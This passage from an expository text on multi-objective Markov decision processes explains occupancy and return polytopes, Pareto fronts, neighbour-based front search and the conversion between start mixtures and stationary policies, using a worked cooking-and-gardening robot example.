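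A policy's position along an edge can differ from its action probabilities. The previous section's robot, which tosses a fair coin between cooking and going out, is two thirds of the way from (cook, water) to (out, water). Denardo and colleagues give the general formula, in which the weight on the policy that always takes action a in the randomising state is μ(s, a) divided by that policy's own visits to s. With c = o = 1/3, the weight on cooking is (1/3)/1 = 1/3 and the weight on going out is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. A robot that always goes out is in the kitchen only half as often as one that always cooks, so its policy needs twice the weight for going out to be as frequent as cooking.

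When two policies differ in more than one state, gradually changing the probabilities from one policy's to the other's usually moves the occupancy measure along a curve. The robot with two fair coins chooses actions with probabilities halfway between those of (cook, back) and (out, water), but its measure is not on the segment between theirs. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* shows that along such a path each entry of the measure is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most the number of states where the policies differ. If the policies differ in only one state, the path is always straight, even if both randomise elsewhere.

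### A product of simplices

A *simplex* is the simplest polytope of its dimension, such as a point, a segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron. The probability distributions over n actions form a simplex with n corners. A randomised stationary policy chooses one distribution per state, independently of the other states, so the set of these policies is a product of simplices. Each face of this product is given by a non-empty set of allowed actions in each state.

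If every state can be a start state, different choices of allowed actions also give different faces of the occupancy polytope, because the policy that randomises evenly over the allowed actions gives a point on the corresponding face with a positive entry for each of them. So the two polytopes have the same face structure. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* proves this assuming only that every policy visits every state, which also holds, for example, when γ > 0 and every action can lead to every state.

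The numbers follow directly:

- There are Πₛ |A(s)| vertices, one for each deterministic policy.
- Each vertex has Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1) neighbours, one for each way of changing a single action.
- The number of faces of all dimensions is Πₛ (2^|A(s)| − 1), including the polytope itself.

For the robot, this gives 6 vertices with 3 neighbours each, and so 6 × 3 / 2 = 9 edges. There are 7 × 3 = 21 faces in total, counting the vertices, the edges, two triangles, three quadrilaterals and the whole solid.

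With 20 states and two actions in each, the polytope has 1,048,576 vertices, but each has only 20 neighbours. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves between neighbouring vertices, so each step in an MDP changes the action in one state. Post and Ye analyse the version that always makes the change with the highest gain, which is the improvement in a state's value from taking the new action once and then following the old policy.

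Suppose the owner wants only food and the robot starts with the policy (out, water), which earns none. Switching to cooking has a gain of 2, switching to tending herbs has a gain of 1, and switching to going back has a gain of 0, so the method moves to (cook, water), with a food return of 2. From there, going back from the garden has a gain of 1/2 × 4 = 2 and the other changes have negative gains. The next vertex is therefore (cook, back), with a return of 3, and no change improves on it. For MDPs in which every action has only one possible outcome, as in the robot's world, Post and Ye prove that the method takes at most on the order of n³m² log² n steps for any discount factor, where n is the number of states and m is the total number of actions.

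### States that a policy never reaches

Now suppose that the robot always starts in the kitchen. Its plan for the garden then matters only if it goes out, so the six policies have only four different measures:

| Policy | Cook | Herbs | Out | Water | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (cook, water) and (cook, back) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (herbs, water) and (herbs, back) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (out, water) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
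| (out, back) | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The polytope is now a tetrahedron, which the prism approaches as the chance q of starting in the garden goes to 0. The measure of (cook, water) has c = 2 − 2q and w = 2q, and that of (cook, back) has c = 2 − q and b = q. Both approach c = 2 as q goes to 0, so the edge between them shrinks to a point. The edge between the two herb policies also shrinks to a point, so the quadrilateral formed by these four policies flattens into a single edge.

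By the vertex theorem, every vertex still comes from a deterministic policy and every deterministic policy still gives a vertex, but the match is no longer one-to-one. Two deterministic policies have the same measure exactly when they agree in every state that they visit. The match is therefore one-to-one if every policy visits every state, which is guaranteed when every state is a possible start. It is not one-to-one if some deterministic policy never visits a state that has two or more actions. Even a randomised policy can then give a vertex, as long as it randomises only in states that it never reaches. From a kitchen start, (cook, water) and (cook, back) have the same expected return under every reward function, though they would behave differently if someone carried the robot into the garden.

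Unreached states can also change how many neighbours a vertex has. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where it can cook and stay or go out. Going out takes it to the garden or the cellar with probability 1/2 each. It has two actions in each of these places, all leading back to the kitchen. The four policies that cook share one vertex, and the four that go out have one each. The polytope is a pyramid with a square base, and the cooking vertex at the top has four neighbours. The formula Σₛ (|A(s)| − 1) gives three, because it counts the neighbours of a single policy, while this vertex has the neighbours of all four policies that share it.

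The same pyramid appears when long-run averages replace discounted totals. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the counterparts of the vertex and edge results for that case. They assume that under every stationary policy the process keeps returning to just one set of states, which allows it to eventually stop visiting the others. Their upper limit on a vertex's neighbours is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, which is 3 here. So the limit is reliable only if the process never stops visiting any state.

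One way to restore the one-to-one match is to fix the irrelevant choices by convention. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, number the actions in each state and call a policy regular if it takes action 1 in every state it never reaches. Every policy has a regular version with the same expected returns, and different regular policies have different occupancy measures.

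Mifrani and Noll study processes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where a policy may use different rules at different steps. Without the convention, the one-to-one match then requires that every policy can reach every state at every step, so a positive chance of starting in each state is no longer enough. They show that this requirement fails exactly when, for some state and some step after the start, every state has an action that cannot lead to that state at that step. The robot's world does not meet the requirement even with its usual start, where the robot is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the garden. If its first rule is to cook in the kitchen and go back from the garden, it is certain to be in the kitchen at the next step, so its rule for the garden at that step has no effect.

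## The set of return vectors that some policy achieves

Write each reward function as a row of numbers, one per state-action pair, and stack the rows. The result is the reward matrix R. For the robot, with the columns in the order cook, herbs, out, water, back, the rows are

- food: 2, 1, 0, 0, 0
- plant care: 0, 1, 0, 2, 0

In this notation, a policy with occupancy measure μ has the return vector Rμ. For example, (cook, water) has the measure (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), so its return vector is (2, 2).

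The occupancy polytope is exactly the set of all policies' occupancy measures, so the return vectors that policies achieve are exactly the points Rμ with μ in that polytope. This set, the return polytope, is the image of the occupancy polytope under a linear map, so it is the convex hull of the images of the occupancy polytope's corners. Those corners are the deterministic policies' measures, so the return polytope is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' return vectors.

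A corner of the convex hull of finitely many points is one of those points, so every corner of the return polytope is the return vector of a deterministic policy. For each corner p, there are weights w for which p is the only maximiser of w·v over the return polytope. Since w·Rμ = (Rᵀw)·μ, the measures that R sends to p are exactly the optimal measures for the single reward Rᵀw. They form a face of the occupancy polytope, and every policy that reaches p, randomised or not, uses only actions that are optimal for this reward. Li and colleagues state the theorem for worlds in which every state can be a start state, but the argument here holds without that condition.

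### The robot's pentagon

The robot's six deterministic policies have these return vectors:

| Policy | Return vector (food, plant care) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (out, back) | (0, 0) | corner |
| (cook, back) | (3, 0) | corner |
| (cook, water) | (2, 2) | corner |
| (herbs, water) | (1, 3) | corner |
| (out, water) | (0, 3) | corner |
| (herbs, back) | (1.5, 1.5) | interior |

The first five points, in this order, are the corners of a pentagon with area 6.5. Five inequalities describe it: food and plant care are each at least 0, plant care is at most 3, food + plant care is at most 4, and 2 × food + plant care is at most 6. The bound of 4 holds because cooking, tending herbs and watering each earn 2 units of food and plant care combined, walking earns nothing, and the discounted number of steps is 2.

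Each side of the pentagon joins two policies that differ in one state. Starting from (out, back), the robot's owner can go around the pentagon by changing, in order, the kitchen action to cook, the garden action to water, the kitchen action to herbs and then to out, and the garden action to back. The occupancy polytope has nine edges, and R maps five of them to the pentagon's sides. The other four cross the interior. Three end at (herbs, back), and the fourth joins (cook, water) to (out, water), two policies that also differ in only one state.

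### Deterministic policies that are not corners

Under the previous section's reward on state-action pairs, (herbs, back) is the only optimal policy. No weighted sum of food and plant care makes it the only optimal policy, even with negative weights. Its return vector, (1.5, 1.5), is in the interior of the pentagon, so for any weights that are not both zero, some other policy has a higher weighted return.

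Whether a deterministic policy is hidden in this way depends on what the owner measures. Suppose the owner also counts walks back to the kitchen. The three totals then determine all five entries of the occupancy measure, so the return polytope has the same shape as the occupancy polytope and all six policies are corners. If the owner counts only food, the return polytope is the segment from 0 to 3, and both herb policies and (cook, water) lie strictly between its ends.

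Whether a policy's return vector is a corner of the set also depends on the other available actions. A robot that couldn't go out would have four deterministic policies, with return vectors (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The last point is the only one below the line from (3, 0) to (1, 3), so it would be a corner.

In the pentagon, (cook, water) is better than (herbs, back) on both metrics, but a policy can be hidden without being worse than any single deterministic policy. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent that chooses once among three actions and wants to reach two different places. The first action reaches place 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches place 2, and the second reaches place 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches place 1. The third reaches each with probability 0.5. The vectors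 (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) are the corners of a triangle. If the third action reached each place with probability 0.3 instead, neither of the other actions would beat it on both counts, but a fair coin toss between them would give (0.3, 0.4), making the agent equally likely to reach place 1 and more likely to reach place 2.

The return polytope can also have a lower dimension than the space that contains it. If the robot's two metrics were discounted time in the kitchen and discounted time in the garden, they would always sum to 2, and the polytope would be a line segment in the plane from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5).

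### The Pareto front and "achievable" vectors

One return vector *dominates* another if it is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of return vectors that no other return vector dominates. For the robot, the front consists of the sides of the pentagon from (3, 0) to (2, 2) and from (2, 2) to (1, 3). The top side, from (1, 3) to (0, 3), is not part of the front except for its endpoint (1, 3), which dominates every other point on that side.

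If the return polytope has an interior, the front lies on its boundary, because a small step from any interior point can increase every entry without leaving the polytope. The front's location on the boundary depends on whether the user wants each entry to be larger or smaller. For an owner who wanted as little food and plant care as possible, the front would be the single point (0, 0). The return polytope doesn't depend on these preferences, so it is more useful than the front when the user names a target.

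The word "achievable" has two meanings in this literature. Grand-Clément and *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) use "achievable set" for the return vectors of policies. Etessami and colleagues, and Main and Randour in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), call a vector achievable if some policy matches or exceeds it in every entry. The second definition gives a larger set. If the robot couldn't go out, (1, 1) would be achievable in the second sense, because (cook, water) exceeds it. But no policy would give exactly (1, 1), because the robot could waste at most the one step from the garden to the kitchen, so food plus plant care would always be at least 3.

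When this robot has the option to go out, the two sets contain the same vectors with non-negative entries, because it can waste any amount of time. A user who sets minimum requirements can work with either set, but one who wants an exact vector needs the return polytope.

### Tracing the boundary with weighted sums

Scalarisation replaces several rewards by one weighted sum, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. Its optimal return vectors form the face of the return polytope that lies furthest in the direction of the weights. If the robot's owner gives food the weight λ and plant care the weight 1 − λ, the optimum is

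- (cook, back), at (3, 0), for λ above 2/3
- (cook, water), at (2, 2), for λ between 1/2 and 2/3
- (herbs, water), at (1, 3), for λ between 0 and 1/2

At λ = 2/3 and λ = 1/2, two corners tie and the whole side between them is optimal. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the optimum therefore jumps from corner to corner, and a solver that returns deterministic policies never finds the points in between. The points on the rest of the boundary are optimal only when some weights are negative. For example, (out, water) is optimal with weights of −1 on food and 1 on plant care. Points in the interior are never optimal unless both weights are zero.

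*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* defines a convex coverage set as a set that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. The three policies in the list above form such a set when the weights are non-negative.

In a polytope, a return vector is on the Pareto front exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum of the returns for some strictly positive weights. Mifrani and Noll apply this fact to processes with a fixed number of steps. The equivalence can fail for sets with curved boundaries. For example, the top point of a disc is on its Pareto front but is optimal only when the horizontal metric has weight 0.

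*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) describes how to choose the weights systematically. Solving the problem for each choice of weights yields a return vector in the set and an inequality that every vector in the set satisfies, so the method approximates the set from inside and outside. It chooses the next weight vector to be perpendicular to a side of the convex hull of the points found so far.

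For the robot, maximising food gives (3, 0), and maximising plant care gives a tie that includes (1, 3). The line between these points has normal (3, 2), and with those weights the optimum is (2, 2), a new corner. The sides joining it to the first two points have normals (2, 1) and (1, 1). Solving with each of these normals as weights finds no point further out, so the front is complete after five problems.

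### When neighbouring corners differ in one action

Edges of the occupancy polytope join policies that differ in one state. Each edge of the return polytope is the image under R of some face of the occupancy polytope. If that face is an edge, the endpoints of the return edge also come from policies that differ in one state. But R can also map a higher-dimensional face onto an edge, and then the policies at the endpoints may differ in more than one state.

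Suppose watering earned only 1 unit of plant care. The return vectors of (cook, back), (cook, water), (herbs, back) and (herbs, water) would then be (3, 0), (2, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 2). Food and plant care sum to 3 in all four vectors, so the vectors lie on one side of the polygon. The policies at the ends of that side, (cook, back) and (herbs, water), choose different actions in both states.

Any small change to the reward for watering removes this coincidence. If watering earns slightly more than 1, (cook, water) becomes a corner between the two ends. If it earns slightly less, (herbs, back) becomes one instead. In both cases, the policies at neighbouring corners again differ in one state.

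Li and colleagues prove that this is typical. If every state can be a start state, then for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the two deterministic policies at the ends of any edge on the boundary differ in one state. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the numbers are drawn from a continuous distribution. The result is less informative about models written by hand, because people tend to use round numbers and repeated rewards, which make ties much more likely.

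### Searching along the Pareto front

The search by Li and colleagues finds the whole Pareto front of a known MDP by moving between neighbouring policies. It starts by choosing positive weights and solving one scalarised problem, which gives a deterministic policy on the front. This policy goes into a queue, and the search repeats three steps until the queue is empty:

1. Take a policy from the queue, compute the return vectors of all deterministic policies that differ from it in one state, and discard those that another of these neighbours dominates.
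2. Compute the convex hull of the current policy's return vector and the remaining ones, and keep the faces that touch the current policy's point.
3. Keep only the faces that are optimal for some strictly positive weights, which a small linear program can check. Add these faces to the front, and add any new corners on them to the queue.

For the robot, weights of 1 on food and 2 on plant care give (herbs, water) as the starting policy. Its neighbours are at (2, 2), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and (2, 2) dominates (1.5, 1.5). The side to (2, 2) has normal (1, 1), which is strictly positive, so that side is on the front. The side to (0, 3) has normal (0, 1), which is not strictly positive, so that side is not on the front. The search moves on to (cook, water), finds the side to (3, 0), and stops after processing (cook, back). By then it has evaluated all six policies, so it saves no work in this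 small example. With 8 states and 7 actions in each, there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours.

The second step relies on a local property that holds outside the exceptional cases. If the search kept all the neighbours, the local hull would have the same faces around the current corner as the full return polytope. Discarding dominated neighbours can change some of these faces, but not those on the front. At (cook, back), for example, (2, 2) dominates (0, 0), so the search discards (out, back), and the local hull lacks the bottom side of the pentagon, which is not on the front. The search also needs a path along the front to each of its corners. Li and colleagues prove that if the front has more than one corner, each corner has an edge on the front to another. The front could still be in separate pieces, but Mifrani and Noll cite a general theorem that rules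 this out.

The third step is necessary because the front's corners don't determine its faces when there are three or more rewards. Li and colleagues give an example with 4 states, 3 actions and 3 rewards in which one corner lies on an edge of the front but on none of its two-dimensional faces.

The search was tested on MDPs with 5 and 8 states. With three rewards and 5 to 7 actions, it was compared with a benchmark that computes the hull of all non-dominated deterministic policies. The search found every face of the true front in all cases. The benchmark's running time rose steeply with the number of actions.

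On problems with four rewards, they compared how long the neighbour search and optimistic linear support took to find the front's corners. Optimistic linear support repeatedly solves a scalarised problem for the most promising weights. Both methods were fast on the smallest problems, but optimistic linear support slowed down much more as the problems grew. It solves a new MDP for every corner and compares the new weights with the earlier ones, whereas the neighbour search solves one MDP and then only evaluates policies. All the test problems were small, and the neighbour search needs exact knowledge of the transitions and rewards.

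### Long-run average costs

Luo and Pappas prove the image theorem for long-run averages, under the same assumption as their results on vertices and edges. Their metrics are costs to be minimized. The Pareto front is a continuous surface of flat pieces on the boundary of the return polytope.

Their example is a sensor that tracks a moving system and sends its estimates over an unreliable radio link. At each step it either transmits or stays silent. The state is the time since the last successful update, up to some cap, and the two quantities to minimize are the average estimation error and the average transmission rate. If each transmission incurs a fixed penalty and the error doesn't grow too fast for the link, the best policy is a threshold policy, which transmits once the time since the last update reaches a certain value.

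The corners of the front are therefore threshold policies. The number of policies neighbouring a corner equals the cap on the waiting time, but only those with the next lower and next higher thresholds matter. Luo and Pappas can compute the front by stepping through the thresholds, without solving any MDP.

Luo and Pappas calculate results for a pendubot, a two-jointed robot arm, with various delivery probabilities. When 30% of transmissions arrive, a single threshold policy is optimal for every fixed penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so all penalties in that range lead to the same corner of the front. They also replace the fixed penalty with one that rises steeply once the sensor transmits about 60% of the time. The best point is then on an edge of the front, so the sensor has to randomise between two thresholds.

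One of their general statements, that an edge is on the front whenever both its corners are, is too strong. The triangle from the example by Etessami and colleagues is a counterexample, and it also arises for long-run averages with one state and three actions. All three corners are on the front, but (0.5, 0.5) dominates (0.3, 0.4), the midpoint of the edge from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.8). The search by Li and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests each edge separately.

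### A fixed number of steps

Mifrani and Noll show that the return vectors of a process with a fixed number of steps again form the linear image of a polytope. The corners of that polytope come from all deterministic policies, including those that use different rules at different steps. If every policy can reach every state at every step, the number of corners is the number of deterministic rules for one step, raised to the power of the number of decision steps.

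Their search also moves between neighbouring corners and uses a linear program to test whether each is on the Pareto front, but the corners are those of the polytope of state-action frequencies, not the return polytope. It therefore lists every deterministic policy whose return vector is on the front, even if that vector is not a corner of the return polytope.

In an experiment, a designer chooses the two components of a system one after the other in random order, and the metrics are cost and reliability. With 5 options for each component, there are 625 deterministic policies, and an average of 12.5 were on the front. With 100 options for each, there are 100 million deterministic policies, and an average of 30.7 were on the front. Each average is over 100 random problems.

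In the 5-option problem listed in full, ten deterministic policies are on the front, but they have only seven different return vectors. Four of these are corners of the return polytope, and the other three are midpoints of the edges between them, each shared by two policies. The midpoints occur because each component is equally likely to come first. A policy that picks one option for component 1 if it comes first and another if it comes second produces each of two designs half the time, so its return vector is the average of the two designs' return vectors.

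Neighbouring corners here differ in two decisions because one component's option changes at both steps. The rewards are the same at both steps. The qualifier "almost all" excludes this kind of coincidence, but here it comes from an ordinary engineering model.

### How many corners there can be

The return polytope has at most as many corners as there are deterministic policies, and often far fewer. Suppose an agent visits 20 rooms in a fixed order, whatever it does, and chooses between two actions in each. With two reward functions, the return polytope is a sum of 20 line segments in the plane, so it has at most 40 corners, although there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

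If each state-action pair has its own reward, which is 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, the return polytope is the occupancy polytope, so policies with different occupancy measures have different return vectors. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly notes that the number of corners can be exponential in the number of states.

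A Pareto front can have very many corners even with only two metrics. Etessami and colleagues prove this where the metrics are the probabilities of reaching a red state and a blue state. They show that some MDPs with n states have a Pareto front with at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in n but more slowly than an exponential.

The proof starts from known road networks in which roads run from each layer to the next, every road has two costs, such as time and money, and the trade-off curve between the total costs has that many corners. In the MDP, taking a road leads to the next place with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it may lead to red or blue, with a higher chance of red if the road's first cost is low and of blue if its second cost is low. The agent reaches each layer with half the probability of the one before, so the construction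 doubles the chances of red and blue at each layer to compensate. The total probability of red then falls linearly with the route's first total cost, and the same holds for blue and the second total cost, so each corner of the trade-off curve gives a corner of the front.

The same idea works for discounted totals with a single start state. Suppose the reward vector for taking a road in layer i is the negative of the road's two costs, divided by γⁱ. The discounting then cancels, and the agent's return vector is the negative of the route's two total costs. So any method that lists all corners, including the neighbour search, can take more than polynomial time even with two rewards.

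### The value-function polytope

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) studies a set that is easy to confuse with the return polytope. It uses a single reward and plots each stationary policy's expected return from every start state, so the axes are states instead of rewards. The paper shows that this set is a finite union of convex polytopes, but the set need not be convex, and its corners need not come from deterministic policies.

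A variant of the robot's world shows both effects. Suppose the robot can't tend herbs, and the single reward is 1 for cooking and 4 for watering. The expected returns from the kitchen and from the garden, in that order, are

- (0, 0) for (out, back)
- (2, 1) for (cook, back)
- (2, 8) for (cook, water)
- (4, 8) for (out, water)

The value functions of all stationary policies fill two triangles that touch at (2, 4). The first has corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 4), and the second has corners (2, 4), (2, 8) and (4, 8). Only policies that water with probability 0.6 have the value function (2, 4), so no deterministic policy achieves it. The point (1, 4), halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 8), is in neither triangle.

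A start mixture of (out, back) and (cook, water) with equal probability has an expected return of 1 from the kitchen and 4 from the garden. For each start distribution, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, but that policy depends on the start distribution, and no single stationary policy matches the mixture from both places. The return polytope avoids this problem because it is defined for a fixed start distribution.

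## Mixing policies to reach points between the corners

Suppose the robot's owner wants an expected total of exactly 1 unit of food and 1 unit of plant care. No deterministic policy has the return vector (1, 1). But (1, 1) lies on the segment between (0, 0), the return vector of the policy (out, back), and (1.5, 1.5), the return vector of (herbs, back), because two thirds of (1.5, 1.5) plus one third of (0, 0) is (1, 1). The robot can mix the two policies with these weights in several ways, but not all of them give an expected return of (1, 1).

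### Three ways to use the weights

In a start mixture, the robot draws (herbs, back) with probability 2/3 or (out, back) with probability 1/3 before the first step, and then keeps to it. Once it has drawn policy i, it takes action a in state s at step t with the same probability as policy i. Its overall probability of doing so is therefore the weighted average of the policies' probabilities. Discounting and adding up over t gives

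μ = λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + …

where policy i has the weight λᵢ and the occupancy measure μᵢ. The return vector is Rμ, so it is the average of the policies' return vectors with the same weights, and the robot gets exactly (1, 1).

A randomised stationary policy can achieve the same expected returns without remembering which policy was drawn at the start. The start mixture's occupancy measure is 1 for tending herbs, 1/3 for going out and 2/3 for going back. Tending herbs and going out are the kitchen actions, so dividing their values by their sum, 4/3, gives their probabilities in the kitchen, 3/4 and 1/4. In the garden, the policy always goes back.

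The robot could also average the action probabilities of the two policies, so that it tends herbs with probability 2/3 at every kitchen visit. This is the same as randomly choosing between the two policies again at every step. The flow equations then give 9/7 discounted kitchen visits, so the robot tends herbs for 2/3 × 9/7 = 6/7 discounted steps, which is below the target.

| Method | What the robot randomises | Return vector |
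|---|---|---|
| Start mixture | the policy, once: (herbs, back) 2/3, (out, back) 1/3 | (1, 1) |
| Matching stationary policy | each kitchen action: herbs 3/4, out 1/4 | (1, 1) |
| Averaged action probabilities | each kitchen action: herbs 2/3, out 1/3 | (6/7, 6/7) |

The literature uses the term "mixed policy" inconsistently. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, use it for a policy that tosses a biased coin between two deterministic policies at every step, while Denardo and colleagues use it for a policy that makes a single random draw at the start.

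### From start weights to action probabilities

The general conversion follows from counting visits. Of the start mixture's visits to state s, policy i contributes λᵢμᵢ(s), and it takes action a on a share πᵢ(a | s) of them. The matching stationary policy is therefore

π(a | s) = Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ(s)

In each state, a policy's weight is its share of the visits to that state. For the target (1, 1), (herbs, back) contributes 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 to the kitchen visits and (out, back) contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so herbs get weight 1/(4/3) = 3/4 in the kitchen. The weight of (out, back) there is 1/4, less than its 1/3 share of the mixture, because a robot that goes out is in the kitchen less often.

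When two policies differ in several states, the weights usually have to differ from state to state. For example, a start mixture of (cook, back) and (out, water) with probability 1/2 each has an occupancy measure of 0.75 for cooking, 0.25 for going out, 0.75 for watering and 0.25 for going back. The matching stationary policy cooks and waters with probability 3/4 each, so (cook, back) has a weight of 3/4 in the kitchen but only 1/4 in the garden. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, call stationary policies of this kind "chattering". They choose among the same few deterministic policies in every state, but with weights that can depend on the state.

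In this example, no single weight applied at every step reaches a point between the ends of the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 3). If the robot follows (cook, back) with probability λ at each step and (out, water) otherwise, its food and plant care add up to 3 − 4λ(1 − λ), which is less than 3 for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, while every point on the segment has a sum of 3. With λ = 1/2 the robot ends up at (1, 1), the owner's target, while the start mixture with the same weights gives (1.5, 1.5). Walking earns nothing, and under either policy alone the robot walks at most once per run, but if it redraws the policy at every step, it can walk back and forth many times.

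Averaging the policies' action probabilities is exact if the policies have the same visit count in every state where they differ. For example, (cook, back) and (herbs, back) both make 1.5 kitchen visits, so flipping a fair coin between cook and herbs at every kitchen visit gives the same return vector as flipping a fair coin between the two policies at the start.

Luo and Pappas derive the same conversion for the long-run averages of two policies that differ in one state. They divide time into cycles that begin at each return to that state. If the cycles last 2 steps under one policy and 6 under the other, an agent that chooses between the policies with a fair coin at the start of each cycle spends a quarter of its time in the short cycles. It would have to choose the short cycle with probability 3/4 to split its time equally between the two policies.

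### Coin tosses on the boundary

Averaging action probabilities is less harmful on the boundary of the return polytope. If two policies are both optimal for the same weighted sum of the rewards, every action they use in the states they reach is optimal for that sum. If the averaged policy reaches no other states, it also uses only optimal actions, so its return vector stays on the same face. For long-run average rewards, Ortner proves in *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that randomises among the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal, provided every policy can get from any state to any other.

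Two policies can have equal average returns and still give a different average when combined state by state. In Ortner's example, an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and in each it can earn 0 or 1. One policy earns 1 only in the first state and another earns 1 only in the second, so each averages 1/2 per step. An agent that follows whichever policy earns 1 in its current state averages 1 per step.

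With two returns, a face on the boundary is at most a segment. As the bias of the coin changes from 0 to 1, the return vector moves continuously from one end of the segment to the other, so each point in between corresponds to some bias. This is why coin tosses are sufficient when Beutler and Ross maximise one long-run average while keeping another below a limit. They prove that if any policy can meet the limit, either a deterministic policy or a coin toss between two deterministic policies is optimal.

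The bias needed to reach a point still differs from the start weight that reaches it. If the owner wants as much food as possible with a plant care of at least 1, the best point is (2.5, 1), halfway between (cook, back) and (cook, water). A start mixture reaches it by using each policy with probability 1/2, but a robot that decides at every garden visit has to water with probability 2/3. With three or more returns, the face can be two-dimensional, and changing the bias between two policies can then trace a curve that leaves the segment between their return vectors.

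### Splitting a policy at one state

A randomised stationary policy can also be converted into a start mixture. Let π be a randomised stationary policy that visits state s. For each action a that π uses in s, let πₐ be the policy that always takes a in s and copies π everywhere else, and let nₐ be the expected discounted number of visits that πₐ makes to s. Splitting π at s means finding a start mixture of the policies πₐ that has the same occupancy measure as π. Each nₐ is positive, because π visits s and the action chosen in s doesn't affect the agent's first arrival there.

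Suppose the start weights w(a) are proportional to π(a | s)/nₐ. By the conversion formula, the matching stationary policy takes a in s with a probability proportional to w(a)nₐ, and hence to π(a | s). In the other states all the πₐ agree with π. The matching policy is therefore π itself, and scaling the weights so that they sum to 1 gives

w(a) = [π(a | s)/nₐ] / Σ_b [π(b | s)/n_b]

No other weights work, because πₐ is the only policy in the mixture that takes a in s, so w(a)nₐ must equal μ(s, a). This gives the shorter form w(a) = μ(s, a)/nₐ, which an earlier section used to locate policies on an edge. Denardo and colleagues give both forms and credit Altman's 1999 book with an earlier explicit formula.

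For the robot that tends herbs with probability 3/4, the two numbers are (3/4)/1.5 = 1/2 and (1/4)/1 = 1/4. Dividing each by their sum, 3/4, gives the original 2/3 and 1/3.

### Splitting a policy at every state

If a policy randomises in several states, one could split it at one state, then split each resulting policy at the next, and so on. With 20 states and two actions in each, this would produce more than a million deterministic policies, whereas the algorithm of Denardo and colleagues needs at most 21. In general, the algorithm needs at most one policy more than the number of *extra actions*, which is the number of positive entries in the measure minus the number of visited states.

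1. Pick any deterministic policy that uses only actions with positive entries in the measure.
2. In each state where the measure still has at least two positive entries, divide the entry for the policy's action by the policy's own visits to that state. The smallest quotient is the policy's weight.
3. Subtract the policy's measure, multiplied by this weight. In the state with the smallest quotient, this uses up the policy's action, so switch to another remaining action there and go back to step 2.
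4. When no state has a choice left, give the remaining weight to the current policy.

Step 2 uses the largest weight that leaves no entry negative, so the remainder is still an occupancy measure up to scale. Each round eliminates at least one extra action, which limits the number of rounds.

The earlier robot with a fair coin in each place has a measure of 0.5 for every action except tending herbs, so it has two extra actions. For the first policy, (cook, back), the quotients are 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 in the kitchen and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in the garden. The policy gets the smaller quotient, 1/3, as its weight, and subtracting its share leaves no cooking, 0.5 for going out, 0.5 for watering and 1/3 for going back. The kitchen action therefore changes to going out. The next policy, (out, back), gets a weight of 1/3 from its garden quotient, (1/3)/1, and subtracting its share leaves nothing for going back.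 The last third goes to (out, water). The robot with two coins therefore has the same occupancy measure as a start mixture of (cook, back), (out, back) and (out, water) with equal probabilities. The return vectors of these policies, (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 3), average to (1, 1), which is also the return vector of the robot with two coins.

The result depends on which policy comes first. Starting with (cook, water) gives quotients of 0.5/1 = 1/2 in both states, so a weight of 1/2 uses up cooking and watering at the same time. The remainder is half the measure of (out, back), so two policies are enough. In such a tie, Denardo and colleagues insert a policy with weight 0, here (out, water) or (cook, back), so that successive policies in the list still differ in only one state.

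A mixture must sometimes give one of its policies zero weight. In the paper's example, an agent starts in one of two states with probability 1/2 each and never leaves it. The discount factor is 1/2, and the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step. All four entries of its occupancy measure are 0.5, whereas a deterministic policy has an entry of 1 for the action it takes in each state. Consider a mixture of three different deterministic policies that matches this measure, where each policy differs from the previous one in a single state. The third policy then takes the opposite action from the first in both states. In the state that changes first, only the first policy takes the original action, so its weight must be 1/2. In the other state, only the third policy takes the new action, so its weight must also be 1/2, which leaves zero for the second policy.

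Ortner also relates a policy that randomises between two actions in each of n states to n + 1 deterministic policies, but in terms of the long-run share of time spent in each state. The deterministic policies can be chosen more freely, and the coefficients come from determinants. Some coefficients can be negative, so although the formula gives how often an agent visits each state, the agent can't always use the coefficients as probabilities for picking one of the deterministic policies at random.

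### How much mixing a target needs

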